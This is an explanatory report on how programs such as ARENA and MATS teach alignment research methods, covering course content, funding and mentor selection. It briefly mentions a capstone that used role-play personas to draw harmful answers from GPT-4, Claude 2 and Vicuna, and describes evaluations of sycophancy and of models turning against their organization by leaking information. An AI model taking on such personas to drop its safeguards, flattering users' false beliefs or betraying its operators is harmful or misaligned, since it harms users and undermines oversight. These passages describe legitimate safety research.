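# How training programs such as ARENA and MATS pass on standard methods of alignment research

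## The programs and the route into alignment research

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. It is the technical core of AI safety, which also covers misuse, computer security and policy. Many people enter alignment research through training programs lasting a few weeks to a few months, rather than through a doctorate in the subject. Two of the best known are ARENA, which teaches technical methods in a classroom, and MATS, which places people with an experienced researcher for about three months.

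The reasons are partly historical. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) outside any university in 2000. Alignment was slow to gain a place in academia, and until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. A student who wanted to write a thesis on it had few possible supervisors.

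Speed and money were also major reasons that alignment training developed outside universities. A doctorate can take six years, and people who expect human-level AI within a few years are reluctant to spend that long on a thesis. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The most capable models are also held by companies, and a few private donors have been eager to fund alignment work, which US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding.

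The programs complement graduate school rather than replace it. Safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, according to Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard. Hobbhahn did a doctorate in machine learning as well as MATS. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's course in June 2026, twelve held a doctorate or were working toward one. For them, a short program is closer to a conversion course, because they already know how to do research and need to learn the methods of alignment research.

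### ARENA and MATS

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time course of four to five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that also houses several safety organizations and other training programs. Participants spend most days in pairs, working through coding exercises on neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations. In the last week they do a small capstone project. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals but gives no stipend. It also publishes its teaching materials online and runs a discussion group for people who study them alone, so the course reaches many more people than the thirty or so who attend.

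The eighth round, ARENA 8.0, ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026 and drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous round. Twenty-seven people started, about one in twenty applicants, and 26 finished. ARENA's impact report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits better, since ARENA counts eight selected people who could not come in addition to the 27 who started. ARENA calls itself "not a true entry-level AI safety programme" and selects for skill in Python programming and for a likely future in safety work. Eight of the 26 who finished came from safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA planned about 30 places for the ninth round, from October 5 to November 6, 2026.

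MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, works by apprenticeship. Since late 2021 it has placed participants, called fellows (formerly scholars), with mentors from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Fellows do full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. They work in streams, each made up of a mentor or mentoring team, its fellows and its topic. Each stream has a research agenda, meaning a set of linked questions with a stated reason why answering them would make AI safer. The streams fall into seven broad tracks, ranging from experiments on language models to policy and biosecurity.

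MATS's *Summer 2026* compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors, and the weekly routine is similar too. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet a research manager, a member of MATS's staff who helps with strategy and with problems holding up the work. They submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Roughly 80% of those who apply get one, and MATS estimates that about 75% of all fellows carry on, so most stay longer than the initial three months. According to MATS, fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 will receive $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and those on the technical tracks will also get up to $16,000 a month for computing.

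About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process. That is about one in eighteen, close to ARENA's acceptance rate. MATS planned to have 100 mentors for the cohort. The program has grown quickly. While raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, described a program of 100 fellows twice a year. MATS has since planned for summer and winter cohorts of 120 and added an autumn cohort, in what it calls a shift to three fellowships a year. The autumn cohort ended on December 4, 2026. By August 2026, MATS counted more than 630 researchers since its start. It also announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One of the Residency's tracks is for people who want a two-year research post "rather than a PhD or postdoc", so MATS competes directly with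 universities for them.

### Other programs and a typical route

Graduates of several other programs go on to work for the same employers. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, with live discussions in small groups. It says in *Technical AI Safety* that it has trained more than 10,000 people; elsewhere it gives "over 5,000", presumably an older count. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with mentors for three months of part-time, remote work. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. It expected to take over 200 people in the previous round, which had about 80 projects, so it may be larger than MATS in headcount, though perhaps not in hours.

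LASR Labs, in London, puts people into teams of three or four for 13 weeks, and each team writes a technical paper. The Anthropic Fellows Program gives people four months to work on a project with mentors from the company. Anthropic set the pay for its mid-2026 cohorts at $3,850 a week, and says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Constellation's Astra Fellowship brings people to a research center in Berkeley for five months and pays them $8,400 a month to work on experiments or on strategy and governance.

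In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a doctoral student in particle physics becomes worried about AI in the autumn of 2025. She takes BlueDot's AGI Strategy course in the evenings, which is where BlueDot Impact finds most people start, and then its technical course. She applies to ARENA in late February 2026, takes a coding test in March, has an interview in April, and is offered a place on April 15. By the end of June she has built a small language model from scratch, replicated published results and finished a one-week project. In early September she applies to MATS. According to MATS, the first stage consists of two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Later stages include a coding assessment of three to five hours, applications to particular streams, and interviews with mentors. She receives an offer in November, starts on January 19, 2027, and finishes on April 10. She then gets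 an extension to continue her research until some time between late 2027 and the spring of 2028, after which she takes a job at an organization such as UK AISI or Redwood Research.

The physicist takes roughly two years to get from her first ARENA application to the job, and the two programs fill 17 weeks of that time. Few people follow this whole route. According to MATS, Naci Cankaya, now at MIRI, has a master's degree in physics and did research through SPAR and then MATS. Six of the 26 people at ARENA 8.0 had secured full-time safety jobs before the course began. MATS requires no earlier safety experience. The physicist has also been lucky, because both of her main applications were to programs that reject most applicants, although MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before.

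### Who pays

The main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with strong ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given sum. It supports ARENA and provides most of MATS's income. According to the figures in MATS's *Financial Transparency*, cash donations rose from about $6.2 million in 2024 to about $20.9 million in 2025. About 96% of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave smaller amounts. AI companies have given MATS computing credits worth around $100,000 at a time, but they contribute far more in mentors' hours. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article criticizes how a close-knit group of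 like-minded donors funds a sizable share of the programs that train alignment researchers.

### Research areas, recipes and exemplars

Much of what the programs teach belongs to a few research areas. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by finding the internal parts that produce it. A trained network is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and its makers can observe what it does without knowing how it does it. If interpretability worked well enough, a researcher could check whether a model was lying by looking inside it instead of asking it. Another area is evaluations, or evals, which test a model's behavior to find out what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or whether it behaves worse when it appears that nobody is watching.

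Scalable oversight studies how people can supervise work they cannot check unaided, a problem that grows as models improve. One proposal has two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one. Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the four areas. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to ask what it means for a system to have goals, and when people could be justified in trusting it. One MATS mentor in this area judges an applicant's fit roughly by philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Interpretability and evaluations suit exercises because students can run the code and check for the expected result. Agent foundations is mostly unsuited to such exercises, and ARENA has no week on it.

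A successful exercise teaches a research recipe, a combination of model, task, tool, measure and form of conclusion that a researcher can apply to a new question. ARENA's participants learn one by replicating a well-known paper on a task called indirect object identification. The model is GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. The main tool is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which parts change the output. The measure is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. The conclusion is a circuit, a set of internal parts that do the job together. The rest of the recipe still applies when the kind of sentence or the model changes, and ARENA suggests using the method to interpret other circuits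 as a possible capstone.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, used the term "exemplar" for a solved problem from which students learn what counts as a good question and a good answer. The paper on indirect object identification is an exemplar, and the procedure a student takes away from it is a recipe. Someone who works through the paper also absorbs, without being told, the ideas that a behavior small enough to describe in one sentence is worth a paper and that a diagram of interacting parts counts as an explanation. Both ideas may be right, but the student has learned them by practice and has probably not heard them argued for.

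Teaching standard methods can both speed newcomers up and narrow the field. A physicist who might have floundered for a year on her own can instead have a paper within months, though it may look much like thirty others. Much depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have stayed in physics, her project adds to alignment research without directly displacing a more unusual one, though it increases the share of standard work. It also uses a mentor's hours and a donor's money that might have gone to a more unusual project. If she would have entered the field anyway and spent that year on an unusual idea of her own, the field gains a competent paper but loses the idea, and it is hard to judge whether that was a good trade without knowing how good the idea was.

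## What ARENA's exercises teach

An ARENA exercise explains an idea, gives the student a function to complete, and usually ends with a test or a plot that shows whether the code works. In many of the exercises, students reproduce a published paper in small steps. The format comes from a bootcamp that Redwood Research held twice in 2022.

### From MLAB to ARENA

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) first took place in Berkeley in January 2022, with 28 participants. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Buck (2021) wrote that its curriculum was designed by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. A second round followed in August, and Redwood has no plans for a third.

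Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. They rebuilt an image-recognition network, wrote a simplified copy of PyTorch (the library most researchers use to build neural networks), wrote the early language models GPT-2 and BERT from scratch, and trained simple reinforcement learning agents. Many were surprised that so little of the main curriculum was about alignment. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* explains that aligning these systems takes basically the same skills as understanding them in general, so students may as well study the systems first. Shlegeris also preferred small coding exercises to reading papers or replicating whole ones, because people learn faster when they find out quickly whether something works.

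ARENA kept MLAB's pair work and small exercises. *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 round, lists MLAB as one of the curriculum's main sources, along with a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, learned about indirect object identification from a talk at the second MLAB. Redwood, which ran MLAB, also produced the paper on that task, so it supplied both the format of ARENA's course and one of its main examples.

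ARENA departs from MLAB by building exercises around papers. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall explains that he first looks for working code, then replicates the main results himself, often in one intense weekend, and finally divides his notebook into exercises that each test a single idea. Students therefore reproduce a paper's results without planning the replication, because McDougall has already decided which results to reproduce, in what order, and how to split up the code.

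### The course week by week

The first week covers neural network basics and is optional, though 25 people took it at ARENA 8.0. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights. Students build several kinds of network in PyTorch and then write their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. They also learn to use a logging tool to compare training runs. ARENA sends them about eight hours of reading and exercises before they arrive.

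The next week covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Its attention heads move information from one token to another. Students build GPT-2, train a transformer and generate text with it. They then begin to study trained models with TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's internal values as it runs.

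ARENA's early exercises cover induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that the same token will follow it again. Later exercises cover indirect object identification and then superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features. They are small networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a few active and hopefully readable features. Students also train linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property, such as whether a statement is true, from the internal values. They use steering vectors to change the model's behavior by adding a chosen direction to those values.

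This is more than most people can finish in a week. Some participants told ARENA that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. The week was still the most popular, the favorite of 9 of the 26. Since early 2026 ARENA has also had a chapter called Alignment Science, with five sets of exercises, each designed to take one or two days. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Others cover the reasoning that models write before they answer, and AI agents that investigate other models.

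In the reinforcement learning week, students train programs that learn by trial and reward. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Policy gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far any one update can move those probabilities, which keeps training stable. Students write a DQN agent and a PPO agent, then use PPO for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a language model's answers determine its reward. A newer part of the week covers rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. AI companies use the same methods to make models more capable, which helps explain why ARENA selects applicants who are likely to work in safety.

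The evaluations week begins with threat modelling, which means working out how a particular ability or tendency of a model could lead to harm. Students write test questions, use a language model to generate more, and run the test with Inspect, a library from UK AISI. They then build and test agents, which are language models that can use tools and take many steps toward a goal. The week also includes some material on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Only one participant in ARENA 8.0 chose this week as a favorite.

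The last week includes both the capstone and career talks by people from safety organizations. Scalable oversight has no chapter of its own, though it was among the topics ARENA 8.0 participants requested most often.

### Activation patching, step by step

The exercises on indirect object identification show best what a student does in detail. McDougall built them from a notebook by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, and then added material from the paper itself. The student starts with two prompts that differ in one word:

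- Clean prompt: "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to"
- Corrupted prompt: "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to"

The clean prompt should end with "Anna" and the corrupted one with "Tom". Both must have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The student measures the logit difference, which is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". Suppose it is 3 on the clean prompt. The ratio of the two probabilities is then e³, so "Anna" is about 20 times as probable as "Tom". If the difference is -1 on the corrupted prompt, "Tom" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Anna".

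The student now looks for the parts of the model that make the difference:

1. Run the clean prompt and store all the internal values.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen place replace the internal values with the stored ones from the clean run.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual and measure the logit difference.
4. Repeat for every other place of interest.

Suppose that patching one place raises the logit difference from -1 to 1. To put the result on a common scale, the student computes a normalized score:

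score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, a score of 0.5 that it closed half of the gap between the corrupted and the clean result, and a score of 1 that it fully restored the clean result. A negative score means that the patch pushed the model further toward the wrong name. The effects of different patches need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the computation happens at the patched location.

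Nanda's notebook uses eight prompts, made from four sentences with each name in turn as the giver, so that any general preference the model has for one name cancels out. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and -3.55 on the corrupted ones, because the corrupted set is the same eight prompts with the members of each pair swapped. Each prompt has 15 tokens and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so patching every position at every layer takes 180 runs.

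When the results are plotted as a grid, almost all of the effect appears at two positions. In the early layers it is at the repeated name (the second "Tom" in the clean prompt above). Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the final word, "to", where the model has to produce its answer.

The student then patches the attention heads one by one. The results suggest that a few heads in layers 3 to 6 detect that a name has occurred twice, some in layers 7 and 8 carry that information to the final word, and heads in layer 9 use it to pick out the other name and copy it to the output. Some details don't fit this account as well. Certain heads in layers 10 and 11 work against the right answer, and two of the early heads attend to the word after the first "Tom" instead of to the name itself. The latter behavior is typical of induction heads, which the student has already met, though Nanda calls it mysterious.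 The published circuit has 26 heads in seven categories, and finding it took more rigorous methods than the notebook's.

Activation patching shows which parts of the model matter but not how they connect, so ARENA's students then learn path patching, which tests one connection at a time. The choice of prompts also limits what students can find. In the exercise, a name should come next in both prompts, so the parts of the model that detect this do the same thing in both runs, and patching them has no effect.

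The direction of the patch matters too. If the model needs two heads to get the answer right, copying the clean values of just one into the corrupted run may do nothing, and a student could wrongly dismiss both. Copying corrupted values into the clean run would reveal them, because breaking either head would spoil the answer. But if either head is enough on its own, corrupting one in the clean run may do nothing, while restoring one in the corrupted run would reveal it. It is therefore safest to patch in both directions.

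### What a student takes from the exercise

People who finish these exercises know how to use the TransformerLens library, which makes some ideas easier to try than others. Nanda wrote it to keep the time between an idea and its result as short as possible, so that research can "feel like play". Editing the output of an attention head takes a few lines of code. The library helps much less with ideas that require training a new model or studying how people use one.

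Students get used to working on a small model, GPT-2 small, which fits on a cheap graphics card. McDougall avoids exercises that need a lot of computing power. GPT-2 small is a sensible model to learn on, but it dates from 2019, and a circuit found in it may not exist in a current model.

Each prompt in the task has one right ending, and the paper has already described the circuit, so a student whose plot looks wrong can be fairly sure her code is at fault. In new research, she might know the right endings but wouldn't know the circuit, so an odd plot could mean a bug, a bad choice of prompts or a discovery. The exercise gives her little practice in telling these apart.

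The logit difference is a good measure for this task because it mostly isolates the choice between two names. The model also has to determine that a person should come next, and that a name fits better than "her" or "the", but subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes most of that from the result. The measure suits any behavior that comes down to a choice between two tokens, but it is much harder to use for judging whether a page of advice is honest.

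Finally, the student learns to present her conclusion as a circuit. Nanda argues that finding where a computation happens is a key step, because a computation spread across the whole model is much harder to explain. That is a fair reason to begin with behaviors concentrated in a few places. But a student who has seen only such cases can't tell how common they are, and she may give up on a behavior that is more spread out.

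McDougall's rules for choosing exercises strengthen this tendency. He wants topics in active areas of research that teach both theory and coding, and he wants each section to end in a satisfying result. He left out one influential technique partly because it required rigor and careful execution of an exact algorithm, and did not seem satisfying for students to implement. These are good rules for a course, but they also mean that ARENA mostly teaches methods that give a clear result within a day, and nobody has shown that those are the methods alignment most needs.

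### An evaluation built in Inspect

An evaluation has a similar set of parts. Suppose a student worries that a chatbot will agree with its users' mistakes, so a patient who is wrong about a drug gets reassurance instead of a correction. This worry is her threat model. She then decides whether to test what the model can do or what it tends to do. Here she tests what it tends to do, since the model may well be able to give the right answer and still not give it.

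A student writes a few multiple-choice questions in which the user states a false belief, has a language model generate several hundred more, and removes the bad ones. In Inspect, the questions form a dataset. As UK AISI explains, a solver then obtains an answer to each question and a scorer judges it. The solver can be a single call to the model or a full agent with tools. The scorer can compare text or have another model grade the answer.

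If the model agrees with the user's false belief on 90 of 300 questions (30%), it might have given some of those false answers anyway. The student therefore asks the same questions without the user's opinion. If the model now picks the false answer 36 times (12%), the difference of 18 percentage points, give or take about 6, is a better estimate of how often the user's opinion leads the model to the false answer.

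In this exercise she learns a different library and works with a current model over the internet instead of a small one on her own machine. The task is a set of questions with marked answers, the measure is a percentage, and the conclusion takes the form "this model does this in X% of cases under these conditions". The method is easy to reuse, since a new set of questions makes a new evaluation.

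A participant who builds an evaluation has no published circuit to check her result against. A high score could mean that the model gives in easily or that the questions are badly written, and the code runs equally well either way. Participants in ARENA 8.0 often said that the evaluations week gave them less immediate feedback on their progress, and some wanted more guidance on baselines, statistical significance and what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. This gap matters because much of the skill in evaluation work is judging whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

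Ready-made evaluations make reuse easier still. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment* is a version of a published test of whether a model would turn against the organization it works for, for example by leaking information. By changing one option, a researcher can switch the scenario, remove the model's goal from the prompt, or use a different model as the grader. The documentation warns that the options interact in subtle ways and recommends reading the code. One option also works differently from the original test because of a problem in the original. A researcher can get a new result from such a test in an afternoon without fully understanding what it measured.

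### Partners, solutions and teaching assistants

ARENA's written materials are free, and the in-person course adds pair programming. Two students work on each exercise together and have to explain to each other what a line of code is for, which soon exposes gaps in their understanding. Many ARENA 8.0 participants found this the most valuable part of the format and said they also learned skills outside the curriculum from their partners. But participants disagreed about pair programming more than about anything else in the program. They fill out a two-minute form every evening, which ARENA uses to match people who work well together.

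The exercises build on one another, and worked solutions let a pair that cannot finish one function read the answer and go on to the next. McDougall fills his solutions with comments so that students can follow each step, and he writes hints based on where he got stuck himself. However, a hint helps only with a mistake its author foresaw, and a student can easily read a solution, think they understand it, and be unable to write it the next day.

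Teaching assistants deal with the mistakes that nobody foresaw. Participants call one over through a button in Slack, and they praised the assistants for their patience and for admitting what they did not know. About ten of the 26 participants criticized the morning lectures, mostly as too rushed, and about as many praised them.

Participants also learn things in person that are not in the exercises. One most valued "generally orienting myself to what people seem to think is important", and thought this would help with learning independently later. It probably would, though newcomers also pick up a field's opinions about which questions matter from conversations over lunch, much as they do from an exemplar. Guest speakers contribute to this too, such as Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper on indirect object identification and spoke during the interpretability week.

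People who study the materials alone don't get most of this support. By the time of O'Rourke and McDougall's report, the Slack group for independent study had over 300 members. Fifteen MATS fellows working with Nanda had also used the exercises in their training phase, and six of them rated the material among their three most helpful resources. ML for Good writes in *ML4G 2.0* that its bootcamp for beginners draws on both MLAB and ARENA but spends much more time on strategy and governance. zachlipp's *ARENA Tech tips* gave a 2024 study group several ways to run the exercises, including one that needs only a web browser. *Designing language model evaluations*, an anonymous guide from arena-in-12-weeks, is part of a version that spreads the course over twelve weeks.

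Other courses teach much the same content. Under the syllabus in OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, students build GPT-2 small from scratch and replicate a paper or two, such as the one on indirect object identification. They hear lectures in the morning and program in pairs for the rest of the day. A researcher who has taken any of these courses can expect many colleagues to know the same few results.

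### Capstones

In the capstone, students have to choose their own question, within limits. ARENA strongly encourages them to replicate a paper and, if they can, extend it, but it also supports other well-defined projects. For example, it suggests improving path patching.

O’Rourke and McDougall describe four capstones from 2023 that particularly impressed them:

- **Truthfulness in GPT2-XL.** The project looked for directions in the model's internal values that correspond to truth, using the methods of an earlier paper on changing a model's behavior as it runs.
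- **The flow of information in language models.** The project studied how a model stores relevant information and gathers it from different positions in a long prompt.
- **A maze-solving network that had learned the wrong goal.** The project tried to find where in the network the error came from.
- **Automated attacks with personas.** The project had models play characters who would ignore the usual safeguards, and automated the process. It got harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B, and tested 43 categories of misuse.

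The truthfulness project follows a taught recipe most closely, since it applies an existing method to a particular model and a standard set of questions. The work on information flow is also close to the course, because it examines in long prompts roughly what the exercise on Anna and Tom examines in a single sentence. The maze project starts from a network that other researchers had already studied, but it examines how a system comes to pursue the wrong goal, and the network is a game-playing agent instead of a language model. It uses the tools of the interpretability week on a problem that the week's main exercises do not cover.

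The persona attacks drew very little on the course. They rely only on what a user can type, and the 2023 curriculum had no chapter on attacks or evaluations. The project's mentors, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Stephen Casper, may have had more influence on it than any exercise. So a student could go beyond the methods taught within a week, at least with the right mentors. But the organizers picked out these four projects as impressive, and the typical capstone may well have stayed closer to the exercises.

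A week is also very little time to find a research question, and using a familiar method is the safest way to have something to show by the end of it. Several participants in ARENA 8.0 wanted a longer capstone. In 2023, many participants kept working after the course ended, and nearly half were still working on some form of their project when O'Rourke and McDougall wrote their report.

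## How mentors pass on methods and project designs at MATS

A MATS fellow has far longer than an ARENA student to find and answer a question, but she rarely starts from scratch. Her mentor has usually picked her because she can already do work close to the mentor's own. By the time they settle on a project together, she has already taken on some of the mentor's ideas about what makes a good one.

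### Mentors first, then fellows

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisors, the advisors help choose mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their specific projects. For the winter 2024-25 cohort, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisors rated them from 1 to 10, mostly within their own fields. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and added some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. The advisors included Neel Nanda and Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez, who have both been MATS mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and self-ratings did not count, but established mentors still have a say in who joins them.

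Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS lets mentors set the criteria for choosing fellows because it considers them the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. That winter, 429 people applied and 63 took part, but mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Many mentors asked applicants demanding questions. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who works on mathematically provable safety, asked for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden switches and chance. Hardly anyone has a favorite definition without having read about the subject, so the question screened for Dalrymple's interests as well as for ability. Jessica Rumbelow asked what an applicant could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone, which requires less background knowledge.

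Mentors have a practical reason to be this selective. Of those Rocket and colleagues surveyed, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would take time away from their own projects. A fellow who needs a month to learn the basics also uses almost half of a ten-week program doing so.

### How MATS scored applicants in summer 2026

In earlier cohorts, the streams did most of the reviewing themselves. For summer 2026 MATS put a central review in front of them, in which a language model graded applicants' materials. Those who applied for the empirical track, by far the largest, each received a single score:

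score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience bears directly on the streams she is applying to, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%).

The score runs from 0 to 4. Suppose two applicants have the same marks for technical execution and soft skills. One has a 3 for research skills and direct experience, so her mark counts in full. The other has the top mark of 4 but earned it in a distant field, so it counts as 4 × 0.60 = 2.4. The first applicant leads by 0.50 × (3 − 2.4) = 0.3 points, and the second would need a technical mark almost 0.9 points higher to catch up. On a ten-point scale, a 7 with direct experience would beat a 10 with distant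 experience, which would count as 6. Adjacent experience reduces a mark much less, so a 4 from an adjacent field counts as 3.4 and still beats a direct 3.

According to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score went forward to the mentors, and the multiplier applied only to the research part of that score. The mentors then ranked the people who had applied to their streams and were free to disagree with the score. So the multiplier helped determine which applications mentors saw, but it did not decide who got an offer.

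The formula comes from a set of 31 analyses dated May 10, 2026. They are unsigned and are not on MATS's website, but whoever wrote them had MATS's internal application records, referred to MATS as "we" and was helping to plan the autumn round. The publisher is therefore almost certainly MATS (2026).

The weights were a matter of judgment. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* later looked for the values that would best have predicted which applicants the mentors ranked. The best weight for relevant research skill was a little higher, at 0.57 instead of 0.50, and the best weight for machine learning engineering was zero. The relevance multipliers were already close to the best values tried.

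This does not prove that mentors discount distant experience about as heavily as the formula does. The analyst never tried a multiplier above 0.7 for distant experience, and the sample left out most of the applicants already rejected because of their scores. Mentors had ranked only 65 of the 480 applicants in the sample.

A mentor's ranking also predicts poorly how well a fellow will do. MATS found that in three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Results on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to those ratings, perhaps because nearly everyone admitted could already code well.

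Mentors in different areas also look for different skills. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics best predicted which applicants interpretability mentors ranked, followed by relevant research skill. Mentors working on AI control and oversight tended to favor software engineering and soft skills. These estimates are based on a few dozen ranked applicants in each area, but they fit what the work requires.

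A particle physicist who wants to work on interpretability has an obvious first step, which is to do some interpretability before applying to MATS. MATS advises applicants to build a record of work relevant to their chosen stream and recommends ARENA's curriculum for engineering skills. Applicants who follow this advice learn the standard methods before they meet a mentor. An applicant who spends the same months on an odd idea of her own may have less to show for it.

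### Neel Nanda's stream in winter 2023-24

Nanda's stream is the best-documented case of a mentor training people in his own methods. Applicants to the winter 2023-24 round spent about ten hours, and at most sixteen, working on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, then showed Nanda their progress. The task tests research ability more directly than a résumé does. It also gave every applicant practice with the kind of project they would do in the stream, one small enough for one person to make progress on in a weekend.

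Nanda accepted 30 people for about a month of remote training, which began on November 20, 2023. Another 14 sat in with no chance of a place. Rocket and colleagues list four papers that the trainees read in groups: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the paper on indirect object identification, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. ARENA's interpretability week covers similar subjects. Anthropic researchers led three of the papers and Redwood researchers led the fourth, so most of the research the trainees studied as examples came from two organizations.

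The trainees also worked in pairs on research challenges, heard Nanda lecture on core techniques and watched him do research live. The live sessions may have been the hardest part to replace with reading, because a published paper presents the experiments that worked, in an order that makes sense afterwards. Someone watching a researcher at work can see which plot he looks at first, what makes him suspicious and how soon he gives up on an idea.

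One discussion group took up the question "Is Mech Interp Useful?", so the trainees did hear doubts about the whole field. But it would have been awkward for them to be persuaded at that point, because each had just spent about ten hours applying to do interpretability and was now competing with 29 others for a place.

The training ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose his fellows mainly on the results. Ten of the 30 went on to the main program, where each pair continued its sprint project. Each main project had therefore already produced something promising in two weeks. This filter is sensible for a ten-week program because it rules out dead ends early, but it disadvantages ideas that take a month to produce any results.

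Two thirds of the trainees did not get a place, but they had learned the same techniques and read the same papers. Jay Bailey, whom Nanda had turned down a year earlier, told MATS that the training had helped in deciding whether to pursue interpretability long term. Some trainees go on to other mentors. Arthur Conmy, who now runs his own stream, says on his MATS mentor page, *Arthur Conmy*, that he will interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda cannot take.

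Nanda still selects applicants separately from MATS's central review, using a work test that now takes about 12 hours, and his choices can differ sharply from the central scores. In the summer 2026 applicant pool, MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* identifies 23 of his trainees. Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed the central review and eight of the 14 who failed it, almost exactly the same proportion. The mentor doing the ranking may often have been Nanda himself, so this is weak evidence that the central review misses talent, but it does show that a place in a stream can depend more on impressing one mentor than on any general measure of ability.

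### Settling on a project

Most fellows work out a project with their mentor over the first few weeks, without a month of training first. MATS (2026) says fellows spend this period refining or rethinking an initial idea, "learning how their mentor prefers to work" and finding out what counts as good progress in open-ended research. Kuhn thought students absorb this sense of good progress from exemplars, but a MATS fellow can ask the mentor questions about it.

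How much the mentor decides varies by stream. In winter 2023-24, mentors most commonly helped to "shape" their fellows' research, in the words of Rocket and colleagues, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. A team of mentors from New York University let fellows choose among its projects or propose their own that matched a mentor's interests. Conmy discusses project ideas with his fellows. He writes that he likes to be closely involved and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to carry one out quickly.

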